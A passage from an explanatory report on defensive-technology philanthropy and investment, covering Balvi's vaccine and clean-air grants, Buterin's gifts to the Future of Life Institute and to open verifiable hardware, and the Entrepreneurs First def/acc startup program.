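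PopVax has not published the size of Good Ventures' stake. If the whole $7.5 million bought shares, the new investors would together own 15% of a company worth $50 million, or 7.5% of one worth $100 million. Their shares give them an interest in PopVax's profits, which will have to come mostly from products outside the coronavirus pledge. The individual investors may be less willing than a foundation to accept a low return for the sake of public health.

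These sums add up to at least $33.5 million, so Balvi has supplied less than 60% of the funding that PopVax has disclosed. Balvi's money mattered most between 2022 and 2025, when the company was building its laboratory and had no outside shareholders. A change of government also couldn't cancel it. When the American trial fell through, PopVax already had its own plant and enough private support to run a trial abroad. PopVax's experience is probably the best evidence among Balvi's grants for Buterin's view that defenses shouldn't depend on a central authority.

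### Light that disinfects air

Balvi made two large grants to American universities for research on airborne disease. The University of Maryland received $9.4 million for work on germicidal ultraviolet light, led by Donald Milton, an expert on how respiratory viruses spread.

Short-wavelength ultraviolet light damages the genetic material and proteins that germs need to infect people. Some hospitals have used lamps that emit it at 254 nanometers for decades. This light can burn skin and eyes, so installers aim it across the top of a room, and air currents carry germs up into the beam. Far-UVC, usually at 222 nanometers, penetrates much less deeply. The dead outer layer of skin and the film of tears on the eye absorb nearly all of it, so far-UVC lamps can shine on a whole occupied room, including the air between two people who are talking. The lamps also create some ozone, which is harmful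 in large amounts and reacts with other chemicals in indoor air to form new pollutants.

Blake, in *Funding Will Pave Way for Widespread Indoor Deployment of Germicidal UV Disinfection*, quotes Milton's estimate that germicidal systems can kill half the germs floating in a room every two minutes or less. A short calculation shows how strong an effect this is. Suppose a pupil with the flu keeps breathing out virus in a classroom where ventilation replaces the air twice an hour. If the air mixes well, the concentration of virus settles at

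C = E / (λV),

where E is the amount the pupil breathes out per hour, V is the volume of the room, and λ is the rate at which all methods together remove virus. Halving the virus every two minutes adds 30 × ln 2, or about 21 per hour, to λ. The total rises from 2 to about 23, so the concentration falls by about 91%. Very few schools could get the same result with fans and ducts.

Infections may fall by much less than 91%. A child sitting next to the sick pupil breathes in virus before the light can act, and some children catch the flu at home or on the bus. Only a trial that counts infections can show how much they fall, and trials of flu transmission are difficult to run.

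In a trial that the US National Institutes of Health helped fund, Milton's group brought together in a Baltimore hotel five people who had caught the flu naturally and 11 healthy volunteers. They spent days sharing rooms, talking, exercising and handling the same objects, but none of the volunteers caught the flu. The researchers published the result in January 2026 and suggested several reasons: the infected people coughed little, heaters and dehumidifiers mixed the air quickly, and the volunteers were mostly middle-aged and may have had some immunity from earlier infections.

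The 11 healthy volunteers may have avoided the flu by chance. If each had a one in five chance of catching it, and their chances were independent, there would still be a 9% chance that none of them did. The trial therefore doesn't show that flu rarely spreads through shared air. Because nobody was infected, it also can't show whether germicidal light prevents infections. A conclusive trial would need many more people, or a setting such as a nursing home where outbreaks are common.

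The University of California San Diego received Balvi's other large clean air grant, $15 million to found the Airborne Institute under the atmospheric chemist Kimberly Prather. The institute studies how germs and pollutants travel through the air and how to remove them. Its research could help Maryland's project, because chemists need to find out how much pollution ultraviolet lamps create in real rooms. The institute's benefits may take decades to appear, and by then it will have had many other funders.

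### Air filters from a box fan

The University of Connecticut received far less, $300,000, for a much simpler technology, the Corsi-Rosenthal box. This is a cube of air filters with a box fan on top, held together with cardboard and duct tape. The fan pulls air through the filters, which trap dust, allergens and particles that carry viruses. According to the UConn Foundation's *UConn Indoor Air Quality Initiative, Funded Through Cryptocurrency, Works to Protect Schools*, each box takes half an hour and $60 of supplies to build. Marina Creed, a nurse practitioner who treats people with multiple sclerosis, started the project partly to protect patients with weak immune systems.

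The university says the boxes remove 90% of virus-carrying aerosols, but the time this takes depends on the room. A box that supplies 600 cubic meters of clean air an hour to a 200-cubic-meter classroom would add three air changes an hour and take about 46 minutes to remove 90% of the particles already in the air. Two boxes would take about 23 minutes, but the teacher would have to talk over more noise. Schools also have to replace the filters when they clog.

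Creed's team had already placed more than 400 boxes in schools, libraries and shelters before Balvi's gift. Materials for each box cost $60, so the gift would have covered 5,000 more if the team had spent it all on supplies. The team also planned science lessons in which children would build the boxes, and classroom tests with air quality monitors. The monitors measure particles, so the tests can show whether a box cleans the air. To find out whether the boxes keep children healthy, researchers would also have to compare absences or infections in classrooms with and without them.

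In 2024 Connecticut approved state money to build boxes for public schools. Over the previous two years, Balvi had helped a small volunteer effort grow, which may have made it easier for the state to take over. This is a good outcome for a small grant, but the project already had hundreds of boxes and the support of a large university, so it might have won state funding anyway.

### Outbreak alerts and Long Covid

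Balvi gave about $4 million to EPIWATCH, a system at UNSW Sydney that uses AI to search news reports and other public information for early signs of outbreaks. Official reports can take weeks, because a doctor has to see patients, a laboratory has to test samples and a government has to decide to publish. A local newspaper may mention a cluster of strange pneumonia cases before any of this happens.

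False alarms are the main difficulty. Suppose a system monitors 1,000 cities, and a dangerous new outbreak begins in one of them each year. If the system wrongly flags 1% of cities each week, it produces about 520 false alarms a year for every real outbreak. Analysts have to check them, and health officials may stop paying attention. A good test of EPIWATCH would measure how many days before official reports it gives warning, and how many false alarms it produces. EPIWATCH began in 2016, so Balvi's grant paid for improvements to an existing system.

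The Patient-Led Research Collaborative received $3 million. People with Long Covid founded the group in 2020. Its best-known study, a survey of 3,762 patients in 56 countries, appeared in 2021, before Balvi existed. The group used the money for research into the biology of the disease, and patients helped choose the projects.

This arrangement partly answers the complaint that Balvi leaves too many decisions to one donor. Buterin chose the cause, but people who live with the disease decided which studies to fund. They know which symptoms are hardest to bear, though they may need scientists' help to judge whether a study can work. The arrangement also makes Balvi less directly responsible for any treatment that results, since it would share the credit with the scientists, the patients who picked the study and whoever pays for the later trials.

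### Credit when others also paid

Three funders could each claim credit for PopVax's vaccine. The Gates Foundation could say that its $100,000 started the company, Balvi that its millions built the laboratory, and Good Ventures that it paid for growth. Each claim may be true, but if each funder counts the whole vaccine as its own achievement, one vaccine is counted three times. It is more useful to estimate what would have happened without each funder. Without Balvi, PopVax would probably have grown much more slowly, since investors were turning it down and the first Gates grant was small. The Gates Foundation might have given more if Balvi had not funded the company, but nobody can know how much.

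The case for crediting Balvi is weaker where a project was already running, as at EPIWATCH and in Connecticut, or where a government also paid, as with Maryland's flu research. Likewise, Balvi shouldn't get all the blame for the null result of a trial in which nobody caught the flu. That trial wasn't a waste of money, because its result can help the next team design a better one.

The other six grants come to $34.2 million. Even if Balvi paid the entire $20 million for PopVax's vaccine, the total is less than a third of the $190 million that Buterin's research projects received or were due to receive from CryptoRelief. The remaining projects may have done better or worse, but the least successful grants are probably the hardest to find because universities and companies like to publicize their successes.

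| Grant | Stage in 2022 or 2023 | Stage now | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| RaDVaC, $2.5 million | Published designs that members had tried on themselves | Published designs, no approved vaccine | Conflicting antibody tests in a few people |
| PopVax, part of $20 million shared with the Gates Foundation | Laboratory research | Phase I trial, with 14 of 36 volunteers dosed by October 6, 2026 | Strong antibody results in mice, no serious adverse events in people so far |
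| University of Maryland, $9.4 million | Research planned on wider use of germicidal light | Hotel flu trial complete | No infections among 11 exposed volunteers, so no test of whether light prevents flu |
| UC San Diego, $15 million | New institute | Research on airborne germs and pollutants | No measured effect on health |
| University of Connecticut, $300,000 | Over 400 purifiers in use | State funding for purifiers in public schools | Removal of particles, no count of infections prevented |
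| EPIWATCH, about $4 million | Working alert system | Working alert system | Early signals from public reports, no proof of an outbreak averted |
| Patient-Led Research Collaborative, $3 million | Money for patients to direct to research | Grants made to Long Covid studies | Patients' choice of projects, no treatment credited to them |

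## Buterin's other gifts for AI policy and open hardware

Vitalik Buterin has made two other large commitments, with different aims. In 2021 he gave cryptocurrency with a paper value of $665.8 million to the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit whose work includes campaigning for AI regulation. On January 30, 2026, he set aside 16,384 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, for software and hardware that people can check for themselves. The ether was then worth about $45 million. Six weeks later he publicly distanced himself from the Future of Life Institute.

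### What the institute's coins fetched

The institute's coins came from the same windfall as the CryptoRelief donation that led to Balvi. The gift was worth $665.8 million, according to InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute*. That was almost 1,400 times the institute's total income in 2020, which was $482,479 according to the tax filing figures in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*.

A charity that receives coins records them at their estimated value that day, and reports a loss if it later sells them for less. The institute reported losses on asset sales of $123.6 million in 2021 and $90.0 million in 2022. If all of the 2021 loss came from the donated coins, and the institute had sold them all by the end of that year, they fetched

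$665.8 million − $123.6 million = $542.2 million.

If the 2022 loss also came from the coins, the total falls to $452.2 million. Buterin's estimate of around $500 million lies between the two totals. Some of the losses may have come from other investments the institute bought with the proceeds, in which case the coins sold for more than these totals.

### Where the money went

The Future of Life Institute's *2022 Annual Report* (2023) lists $4.4 million in spending on the institute's own activities that year and describes a selection of grants totaling $3.7 million. The institute's *Statements of Financial Position* list $372.7 million in grants to charitable organizations for the same year.

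A large part of this money, $162.6 million, went to establish a sister organization, the Lightcone Foundation, according to Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, a profile for grant seekers. Siviq, another site that collects tax filings, shows Lightcone took in $163.3 million in 2022, so the transfer almost certainly happened that year. The institute also gave $25.0 million to set up the Future of Life Foundation, another related group, though the date of that grant is less certain. Even if both grants date from 2022, they account for only about half of the $372.7 million.

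The institute describes part of Buterin's gift as an endowment, and Lightcone seems to serve that purpose. Lightcone gave the institute $45.2 million in 2025, over 99% of the institute's income, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements*. The institute spent $46.2 million that year, up from $17.4 million in 2024. Lightcone is spending much faster than a university endowment, which is usually meant to last forever. Kindora's *Lightcone Foundation* lists assets of $174.4 million, which would last less than four years at the 2025 rate if they earned nothing, unless other related groups hold more of the money.

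Max Tegmark, the institute's president, also leads Lightcone, and Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, sits on Lightcone's board. Buterin's gift made the institute independent of other donors and largely freed it from the pressure of asking them for money each year.

Some of the money funded research. In 2022 the institute chose eight doctoral students and one postdoctoral researcher as the first Vitalik Buterin Fellows, who study how to prevent AI from causing an existential catastrophe. It also gave $1 million to a University of Cambridge center that studies existential risks, and invited proposals for research on the effects of nuclear war. Grantable's *Future of Life Institute* lists a similar mix of grants for 2024, with $1.5 million for an association of AI safety researchers, $750,000 for the Federation of American Scientists to study AI and global risk, and $620,000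 for work on nuclear war. An unusual grant of $1.1 million helped launch Wise Ancestors, which sequences the genomes of wild species to conserve them.

The institute's best-known policy work was on the European Union's AI Act. In 2021 the Slovenian presidency of the EU Council proposed excluding general-purpose AI systems, such as the models behind chatbots, from the law. The institute kept arguing that the law should cover them, and in May 2022 the French presidency introduced requirements for their developers. The institute calls its role "instrumental". It may be right, but many other groups were lobbying on the same law, and ChatGPT's release that November gave legislators their own strong reason to keep such systems in.

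### Buterin's objections

On March 13, 2026, Buterin complained on X that the institute had moved far from the technical roadmap it originally showed him, according to *Vitalik Warns of 'Authoritarian' Outcomes in AI Lobbying* (2026). The institute's reason, he said, was that human-level AI might arrive soon and somebody had to counter AI companies' lobbying.

Buterin thinks spending large sums on political campaigns can easily have unintended results. According to Particle.news' *Vitalik Buterin Breaks With Future of Life Institute Over AI Lobbying*, he fears that such campaigns could end in a ban on open-source AI. If only a few approved companies could build powerful models, the public would have to trust those companies and the officials who approved them, which is the kind of dependence d/acc is meant to avoid.

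He also objects that technology regulations often exempt national security agencies, which may be among the most dangerous users. Blockonomi's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI's AI Strategy* reports that he compared this to the risk of a pandemic starting in a government laboratory. The AI Act, for example, doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes. But private companies build most of the strongest models, so a law that binds them could still prevent a good deal of harm.

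The break was mild. CoinDesk (2026) reports that Buterin had raised his concerns privately several times, and that some of the institute's recent work had "heartened" him. He praised its "pro-human" declaration on AI, which conservatives, progressives and libertarians supported, and its research on how to stop AI from concentrating power. The institute did not immediately reply to CoinDesk's questions.

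On its *Finances* page, the Future of Life Institute describes Buterin's gift as unconditional and says he has no formal or informal role in its decisions. Its staff develop policy positions, and its five-member board checks that these fit the mission. The institute also refuses money from companies trying to build human-level AI, which matters because it lobbies governments on how to regulate them.

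Buterin is right that the institute has changed, though mostly in scale. It had worked on AI policy since 2017, four years before his gift. In 2022 it spent 15% of its $4.4 million activity budget, about $660,000, on advocacy in Europe and the United States, and another 15% on media and outreach. In 2025 it spent $5.8 million on media and outreach, almost nine times as much. Its largest expense that year was $26.7 million in grants to other charities. Some of them do research and others campaign, so these categories can't show how much of the budget now goes to politics.

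A donor who wanted to fund only research could have restricted the gift to that purpose. Buterin, however, was in a hurry to part with the coins and expected them to raise far less than they did, so he had little time or reason to negotiate terms. An unconditional gift also lets a charity adapt to new circumstances, and AI changed greatly between 2021 and 2026.

In *d/acc: one year later*, Buterin suggested making people legally liable for harm their AI systems cause. If that proved too weak, he wanted governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. The largest AI chips would stop working unless several international bodies approved their use every week. Governments and chip owners would want to be sure that this mechanism did exactly what its designers claimed, so even a regulator could use the sort of hardware Buterin's second commitment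 is meant to fund.

### The case for openness at every layer

Buterin gave his reasons for that commitment four months earlier, in his essay *The importance of full-stack openness and verifiability* (September 2025). He argues that computers now handle people's messages, money and medical data, and will probably handle their votes and perhaps, through brain implants, their thoughts. He doesn't think societies can opt out, because those that refuse useful technology will fall behind. But societies can still choose whether to depend on sealed products from a few suppliers.

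In this essay, openness means that anyone can read, copy and improve a design, and verifiability means that people can confirm that a product follows its design. His example is again Covid vaccines, since a few countries made most of them and many people distrusted them. He also worries that when people can't check technology directly, they will judge it by whether they trust its maker, and may then reject a good device because it comes from another country.

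"Full-stack" matters because a weakness in one layer can undo the protection in the others. Suppose Bob sends Alice a message through a strongly encrypted app. If the operating system on Alice's phone secretly records the screen, a spy can read the message as soon as the app decrypts it. An open operating system would help, but a compromised chip could still leak her encryption keys.

Buterin's argument also covers convenience. He once had to sign a legal form while abroad, which took half an hour and $119 in courier fees. On the same day he signed an Ethereum transaction in five seconds for about ten cents. Digital signatures could save a lot of trouble, but only if people can trust the devices that make them.

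Buterin concedes in the essay that open and verifiable products are often slower and conflict with how many technology companies make money. He would therefore start with uses where security matters most and speed matters least. This seems sensible, and it is much cheaper than trying to replace every chip in a phone.

### What an outsider can check in a chip

For example, suppose Alice keeps her savings in a cryptocurrency wallet, a small device whose chip generates a secret key of 256 random bits. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible keys, far too many for a thief to try. But a dishonest manufacturer could build the chip to produce only about four billion (2³²) different keys. The wallet would seem to work normally, but the manufacturer could try every key within a day or so and empty her account.

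To rule this out, an outsider has to follow the chip through three stages. Engineers first describe its logic in code, known as RTL, which the outsider can read to see how the chip generates keys. Software then converts the code into a layout, usually a GDS file, which specifies the shapes that the factory will form in the silicon. The outsider can check that the layout matches the code. Finally, the outsider can put a finished chip under a microscope and compare it with the layout.

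Few chips allow all of this today. *Trust Everything* explains that a fully open chip has public code and a public layout, which requires the factory to publish the technical rules for its manufacturing process. Two such rule sets, GF180 and SKY130, are public, but they go down only to 130 nanometers, roughly where closed chips were 20 years ago. People mostly use these chips for teaching. Projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra publish the code but keep the layout closed, which lets them use more modern factories. Outsiders could find a weak key generator in the code of such a chip, but not one added later to the layout.

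Inspecting finished chips has limits too. If a factory tampered with 1% of its chips, a laboratory that took apart 300 at random would find at least one bad chip about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). It would almost certainly miss a single altered chip that somebody had mailed to Alice. She would be safer if she could check her own chip without destroying it. Silicon is transparent to infrared light, so a suitable camera can image some of the circuitry through the back of a chip. This works better on chips made with older manufacturing processes, which have larger features. A wallet can use one of these because it doesn't need a fast chip.

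Most people will never do any of this themselves. Alice would still rely on experts, but she could choose which ones, and a manufacturer would have to fool all of them.

### Which projects the ether is for

*Vitalik Buterin Withdraws $45M In ETH To Fund Open-Source Infrastructure Projects* reports that Buterin plans to spend the 16,384 ether over several years on verifiable hardware, privacy software, biotechnology and decentralized infrastructure. Buterin named Vensa, which is trying to develop open silicon for security-critical uses. He also cited his gifts to encrypted messaging apps, work on air quality, and local-first software, which stores people's files on their own devices and still works if the company behind it shuts down.

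These examples show what he likes, and some had received money before the pledge. In November 2025, for instance, he gave 128 ether each to the messaging apps Session and SimpleX. Buterin has sold ether since January, but the sales don't show that he donated the proceeds, and it is unclear how much of the 16,384 ether has gone to Vensa or any other project.

The pledge may also replace some spending that would have happened anyway. Buterin announced it when the Ethereum Foundation, the nonprofit that supports the blockchain's development, was entering a period of "mild austerity". He said he was personally taking on work that the foundation might once have treated as special projects. If the foundation would have spent $10 million on that work in a better year, the pledge adds $35 million to open technology instead of $45 million.

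### What a fall in ether's price does

Buterin pledged a number of coins, so the value of his pledge in dollars moves with the market. At $45 million, each of the 16,384 ether was worth about $2,747. Later in 2026, according to Value the Markets' *Vitalik Buterin's Recent ETH Sales*, the price fell from $1,957 to $1,856 in one evening after President Trump announced higher tariffs. Suppose the money pays for teams of ten engineers, and each team costs $3 million a year:

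| Price of one ether | Value of 16,384 ether | Years of work for one team |
|---|---|---|
| $2,747 | $45.0 million | 15.0 |
| $1,957 | $32.1 million | 10.7 |
| $1,856 | $30.4 million | 10.1 |

The projects would have lost almost $1.7 million that evening alone, enough to pay for more than six months of one team's work. The loss from the date of the pledge to the lowest price in the table is 32%.

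The damage can be greater for chips, because a half-funded chip is useless. If designing a secure chip and preparing a factory to make it costs $20 million, $45 million is enough for two. After the fall, $30.4 million is enough for one, and the remaining $10.4 million covers only about half the cost of the second.

These losses apply only to ether that Buterin still held when the price fell. If he had sold half on the first day and half at $1,856, he would have raised $37.7 million. Selling everything at once would have fixed the budget at about $45 million, much as holding a stablecoin did for Balvi, but the projects would have gained nothing if ether had risen.

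Buterin could also make up the difference himself. At $1,856 per ether, a $45 million budget requires 24,246 ether, or 7,862 more than he set aside. That is about 3.5% of the more than 224,000 ether he still held after his sales. But he promised ether rather than dollars, and he is free to let the projects absorb the loss.

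## The Entrepreneurs First program for defensive startups

Matt Clifford ran def/acc, his program for founders of defensive startups, in the autumn of 2024 at Entrepreneurs First, the London investor he co-founded. Unlike Balvi, Entrepreneurs First hoped to make money. There seems to be no public list of participating companies, but two that probably took part have since raised $9.4 million between them. The program doesn't appear to have run again.

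### Clifford's case for the shield

Clifford came to the idea after working in government. In 2023 he led the design of the UK's Frontier AI Taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute and is now the AI Security Institute. He also took leave from Entrepreneurs First to lead the preparations and negotiations for that November's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the first of its kind. When he returned, he asked himself what he could do about AI from the private sector.

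His answer, in May 2024, was to "strengthen the shield" by helping people start defensive companies. He calls better defensive technology "close to a free lunch" because it is useful whatever one thinks of regulation or popular movements. For example, people who disagree about whether to ban a dangerous AI model may still all want software that is harder to break into.

The argument works better for some shields than for others. Missile defense, which Clifford brings up first, is a hard case. If one country could stop most missiles, a rival might build more missiles or fear that the first country could attack without facing retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses by treaty in 1972 partly for this reason.

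*Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions* (Moulange, 2025) argues that attackers start ahead in biology. A pathogen copies itself, while people have to manufacture and distribute every dose of a vaccine. An attacker also needs only one of the more than 1,500 pathogens known to infect humans, while defenders have to prepare for them all. A tool that helps both sides equally, such as protein design software, therefore leaves defenders behind. Moulange prefers tools that are of no use to attackers, such as microbial forensics, which can trace an engineered pathogen to the laboratory that made it.

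Clifford gave future founders five questions to think about:

- How could a world with millions or even billions of AI agents go well?
- What will governments need if terrorists become much better at hacking?
- How can people keep a shared sense of reality when others are trying to mislead them?
- What would preserve or increase human agency once AI is powerful?
- What would prevent, detect or limit another pandemic, natural or engineered?

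He presents all five, even the last, as questions about AI. None deals with nuclear war, although he began with it. He later defined def/acc even more loosely. Moulange quotes him as saying that it is "about building the infrastructure for the future where our values win". Almost any founder with good intentions could claim to be doing that, so an investor would find the definition of little use in deciding whom to turn down.

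### From a stipend to a SAFE

Entrepreneurs First looks for individuals, many of whom have no company, business partner or settled idea, while most startup investors look for companies. Suppose Alice, who has spent five years on network security, joins on her own. She gets a stipend that covers her living expenses for 12 weeks while she tries out ideas with several other participants. She eventually teams up with Bob, who knows how to sell software to banks.

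At the end of the 12 weeks, Alice and Bob pitch to an investment committee. In return for the stipends, Entrepreneurs First has the option to invest. If the committee turns them down, Entrepreneurs First loses only the stipends and the cost of running the program. If the committee accepts them, their new company gets $125,000 for 8% of its shares, plus another $125,000 through a contract called an MFN SAFE.

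SAFE stands for "simple agreement for future equity". The investor pays now and receives shares later, usually when the company first sells shares at an agreed price, so they don't have to agree on the value of a company that is only a few months old. Unlike a loan, a SAFE has no interest or repayment date. MFN stands for "most favored nation", a phrase from trade treaties. An MFN SAFE usually sets no price of its own, but if the company later offers another SAFE investor better terms, the first investor can claim them too.

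The two halves of the investment can buy very different amounts of the company. The first half values it at

$125,000 / 0.08 = $1,562,500.

Now suppose Alice and Bob raise $2 million from other investors through SAFEs with a cap of $10 million. The cap is the highest valuation at which the money turns into shares, so the $2 million buys at least 20% of the company, counted just before the next sale of shares. Entrepreneurs First claims the same cap, and its second $125,000 buys 1.25%. The existing shareholders keep the remaining 78.75%, which reduces Entrepreneurs First's original 8% to 6.3%. In total it owns 7.55%, compared with the 16% its $250,000 would have bought at the first price.

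The second half therefore costs the founders much less if they can persuade another investor that the company is worth more. They spend another 12 weeks preparing for Demo Day, which ends the program. There, the new companies pitch to investors who might lead a seed round, usually a startup's first large investment.

Entrepreneurs First has its own investors to repay. *Entrepreneurs First*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, records that the company raised $158 million in 2022 from backers including LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and the two founders of the payments company Stripe. Clifford announced no separate fund for def/acc, so the program's money probably came from that $158 million.

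### What was different about this cohort

The financial terms were the same as in every other Entrepreneurs First program. Clifford mainly added his own time and his contacts. He promised to run the program personally and to advise each team it funded. Hoffman joined him for a launch event. Kate Bingham, former chair of the UK's Vaccine Taskforce, agreed to get involved, as did Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, and Jason Matheny, who runs the research institute RAND. Clifford would also take a very small number of teams that were already building something, which would get the investment at the start.

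Others helped with recruitment and computing. Entrepreneurs First extended its deadline for listeners to Rob Wiblin's interview with Buterin on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Microsoft offered the cohort's startups up to $350,000 in credits for Azure, its cloud computing service. If each company could claim the full amount, the credits were nominally worth more than Entrepreneurs First's investment, though they couldn't be used to pay salaries. Entrepreneurs First now advertises the same credits to all its founders.

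Because the terms did not change, founders had the same financial incentives as in any other cohort. The program therefore depended on attracting people who already wanted to build defenses and would keep wanting to, even when a customer offered more money for something else. In an interview for the Cosmos Institute's *What Will You Build For*, Clifford disagrees with the common view in tech that "we are our incentives" and argues that good choices can redirect even very powerful forces. In 2023, Michael Nielsen doubted that appeals to builders' values would be enough.

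### Four companies that fit

The best clue to what the cohort produced is an online list that Entrepreneurs First made for investors at one of its Demo Days. The list has no date, but it seems to come from the first half of 2025. Founders who joined in early September 2024 would have finished their 24 weeks in February. Many of the companies have nothing to do with defense. One makes video ads, for example, and another makes talking companions for children. But four work on threats close to those that Clifford named:

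| Company | Product | Progress claimed at Demo Day | Incorporated in |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelmGuard | Security monitoring for a company's staff and AI systems | Pilots at financial firms, four deals in late-stage talks | Delaware |
| Mutable Tactics | Software for teams of drones | Victory over 75 teams in a Danish-Ukrainian counter-drone competition | Delaware |
| Parakeet Security | Security for voice AI | Six pilots, $250,000 of possible deals | Delaware |
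| ChronosDx | Chip that detects signs of disease | Two government grants, pilots with laboratories | UK |

The list doesn't label any of the four startups def/acc, so their connection to Clifford's program is a guess based on their timing and products. A defensive product is weak evidence on its own, because what seems to be an earlier Entrepreneurs First Demo Day list, from before the program, includes Nplicon, which was developing faster and cheaper versions of the PCR machines that laboratories use to detect viruses. Some of the four might have joined an ordinary cohort if def/acc had never existed.

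### HelmGuard's move into compliance

HelmGuard has raised the most money of the four. According to its Entrepreneurs First profile, chief executive John Daley spent eight years at the data company Palantir, where he led the company's largest cybersecurity deal, worth $200 million over five years. His co-founder, Jack Miller, had researched AI security. They started HelmGuard in 2024 and at first promised to warn companies continuously of threats to their staff and AI systems.

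In September 2026, HelmGuard raised a $7.3 million seed round co-led by the venture capital firms Infinity Ventures and Frontline. Entrepreneurs First invested again. By then, as SecurityWeek's *HelmGuard Raises $7.3 Million for Agentic GRC and Security* reports, HelmGuard was selling a platform for security and also for "governance, risk and compliance", which means tracking a company's risks and showing that it follows the rules.

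Before a bank hires a payroll firm, which will hold the account details of all the bank's employees, it traditionally sends the firm a long security questionnaire and relies on the answers. HelmGuard's AI agents instead collect evidence directly from systems and documents, according to Vestbee's *HelmGuard raises $7.3M to automate risk and compliance with AI agents* (2026). HelmGuard's customers include companies in finance, insurance and healthcare.

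This is still defensive work, because criminals often get into a large company through a careless supplier, but it is only loosely related to the threat of terrorists with AI hacking tools. Compliance departments also have budgets because regulators demand checks, whether or not a particular check prevents break-ins. HelmGuard's closest match to Clifford's first question is a product, still in development, that provides assurance about how other AI agents behave. Coverager's *HelmGuard raises $7.3 million* lists this product and expansion in the United States among the uses for the new money.

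The investment shows that HelmGuard is still operating and that investors expect it to grow, but not whether its customers are safer. Moulange argues that defensive technology matters only if it makes actual defenders better at their work, and would like to see randomized trials that test this. HelmGuard could run one by giving its software to a randomly chosen half of a group of similar companies and counting security incidents in both halves a year later.

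### Is drone software defensive?

Colin MacLeod, a former British Army officer, and Enrique Muñoz de Cote, a specialist in AI for robots, founded Mutable Tactics in August 2024, according to Defence Online (2026). That timing, just before admissions to the def/acc program closed, would fit Clifford's exception for teams that were already building.

In war, jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its operator. Mutable Tactics is developing software that lets a mixed group of air, sea and land drones keep working as a team when this happens. Martin (2026), in *Mutable Tactics closes pre-seed funding round to help military defence drones operate*, announced a $2.1 million investment in March 2026. Seraphim Space, a space technology investor, led the round, and the UK government's National Security Strategic Investment Fund and Entrepreneurs First took part.

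The company won its competition by stopping enemy drones, which is clearly defensive, but an army could use the same software to coordinate an attack. OECD's *UK Startup Develops AI for Autonomous Military Drone Teams* (2026), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents and hazards, cites the risk of military operations with less direct human control. The entry's summary was generated by AI and doesn't represent the OECD's official views, but the concern is reasonable.

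Before developing a technology, Matheny, one of the program's advisers, asks how long a major rival country would take to weaponize it after learning of it. Software built for military drones is already mostly weaponized. It may well protect people if Ukraine uses it to shoot down drones over its cities, but that protection depends on who the customer is, which the founders can't build into the code.

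### The other two, and a later arrival

ChronosDx says its chip can detect substances at attomolar concentrations (roughly 600 molecules per milliliter) in under 20 minutes. A sensor that sensitive could catch an infection very early, but the company describes it as a way to find diseases in general and doesn't mention outbreaks. Parakeet's $250,000 was in its sales pipeline, so it includes deals that customers might still have refused. Both companies' claims date from Demo Day, so they don't show whether either company was still in business in late 2026.

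None of the four clearly addresses Clifford's questions about a shared sense of reality or human agency, perhaps because it is not obvious who would pay to help the public agree on more facts.

Asymmetric Security best matches the spirit of def/acc, though it probably came from a different cohort. Alexis Carlier, who had led AI security programs at RAND, and Zainab Ali Majid, who had investigated security incidents for large companies, founded it in 2025. The company investigates business email compromise, a type of fraud. For example, a thief breaks into a supplier's email account and asks a customer to pay the next invoice to a new bank account. The customer then needs to find out quickly how the thief got in and what else the thief read. Entrepreneurs First says Asymmetric can do this for half what other firms charge.

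Asymmetric raised $4.2 million in January 2026 from investors led by Susa Ventures. StartupIntros, a funding database, lists Clifford among the individual investors. Carlier told SecurityWeek that the company wants to make AI "an overwhelming advantage for defenders", and it plans to defend against ransomware and attacks by governments later. Carlier had worked on AI security for years and didn't need a themed program to become interested in defense. If Asymmetric did join an ordinary cohort, that weakens the case for running a themed one.

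### Why there was no second cohort

Microsoft's announcement invited people to register their interest in "future cohorts", so someone at Entrepreneurs First seems to have hoped to run more than one. Clifford mentions only the program he ran in 2024. EnSpire Oxford's *Entrepreneur First* pages advertised the London programs for spring and summer 2025 without a defensive theme. By mid-2026, Entrepreneurs First's main page for applicants did not mention def/acc.

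Entrepreneurs First seems to have given no public reason for not running a second def/acc cohort, but Clifford's other work is a likely one. The prime minister made him an adviser on AI in January 2025, when the def/acc founders would have been preparing to raise money. He left that job in the summer (Nugent, 2025, *Matt Clifford steps down as UK prime minister's advisor on AI*) and has since gone to work for Anthropic. He is now a non-executive chair at Entrepreneurs First, a role that doesn't normally involve running programs. Def/acc differed from the company's other programs mainly because he was personally involved, so a second cohort without him would have been hard to tell from an ordinary one.

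Entrepreneurs First's move toward the United States is another possible reason. It opened an office in San Francisco in October 2023, and according to Kris Yotam's wiki, startups from its other cities would have to move there and incorporate in the US. Clifford's program made San Francisco optional. By 2026 Entrepreneurs First wanted applicants with "the ambition to build a company in the U.S."

This suits HelmGuard, which already has offices in New York and San Francisco. It is harder for a founder who wants to sell to the British state, since governments often prefer domestic suppliers for sensitive technology. Mutable Tactics, however, was incorporated in Delaware at Demo Day and still attracted a British government fund. In March 2026, *New funding for Hadean* (2026) announced that Entrepreneurs First had invested again in a defense software company whose chief executive describes its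 product as "sovereign". The American emphasis therefore left room for defensive companies, but perhaps less for a London program built around them.

Some interest in the theme survived among junior staff. Two interns, Prince and Josh, ran a 12-hour AI security hackathon in 2025 without first getting explicit permission from Entrepreneurs First, according to *hacking away at p doom*. About a dozen teams had to build something that would help make AI safe and could also grow into a business that venture capitalists would fund. Clifford gave the opening talk. BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety, paid for most of the event.

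That November, BlueDot and the research group Apart held a larger def/acc hackathon in London, this time without Entrepreneurs First as a host. BlueDot Impact's *def/acc hackathon* (2025) invited more than 70 people to spend a weekend building prototypes such as early warning systems for pandemics and tools for screening synthetic DNA orders. Halcyon Futures, a charitable funder, sponsored the event, and the invitation did not require the projects to make money.

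## Whether venture-backed startups can supply public protection

Venture-backed startups can supply protection that customers buy for themselves, such as bank security, much more easily than protection that mostly benefits strangers. Several investors besides Entrepreneurs First now back founders building defensive technology, and most of the companies they name work on AI security. Clean air and vaccines usually need a different kind of buyer or an investor who will accept lower returns.

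### Why take investors' money

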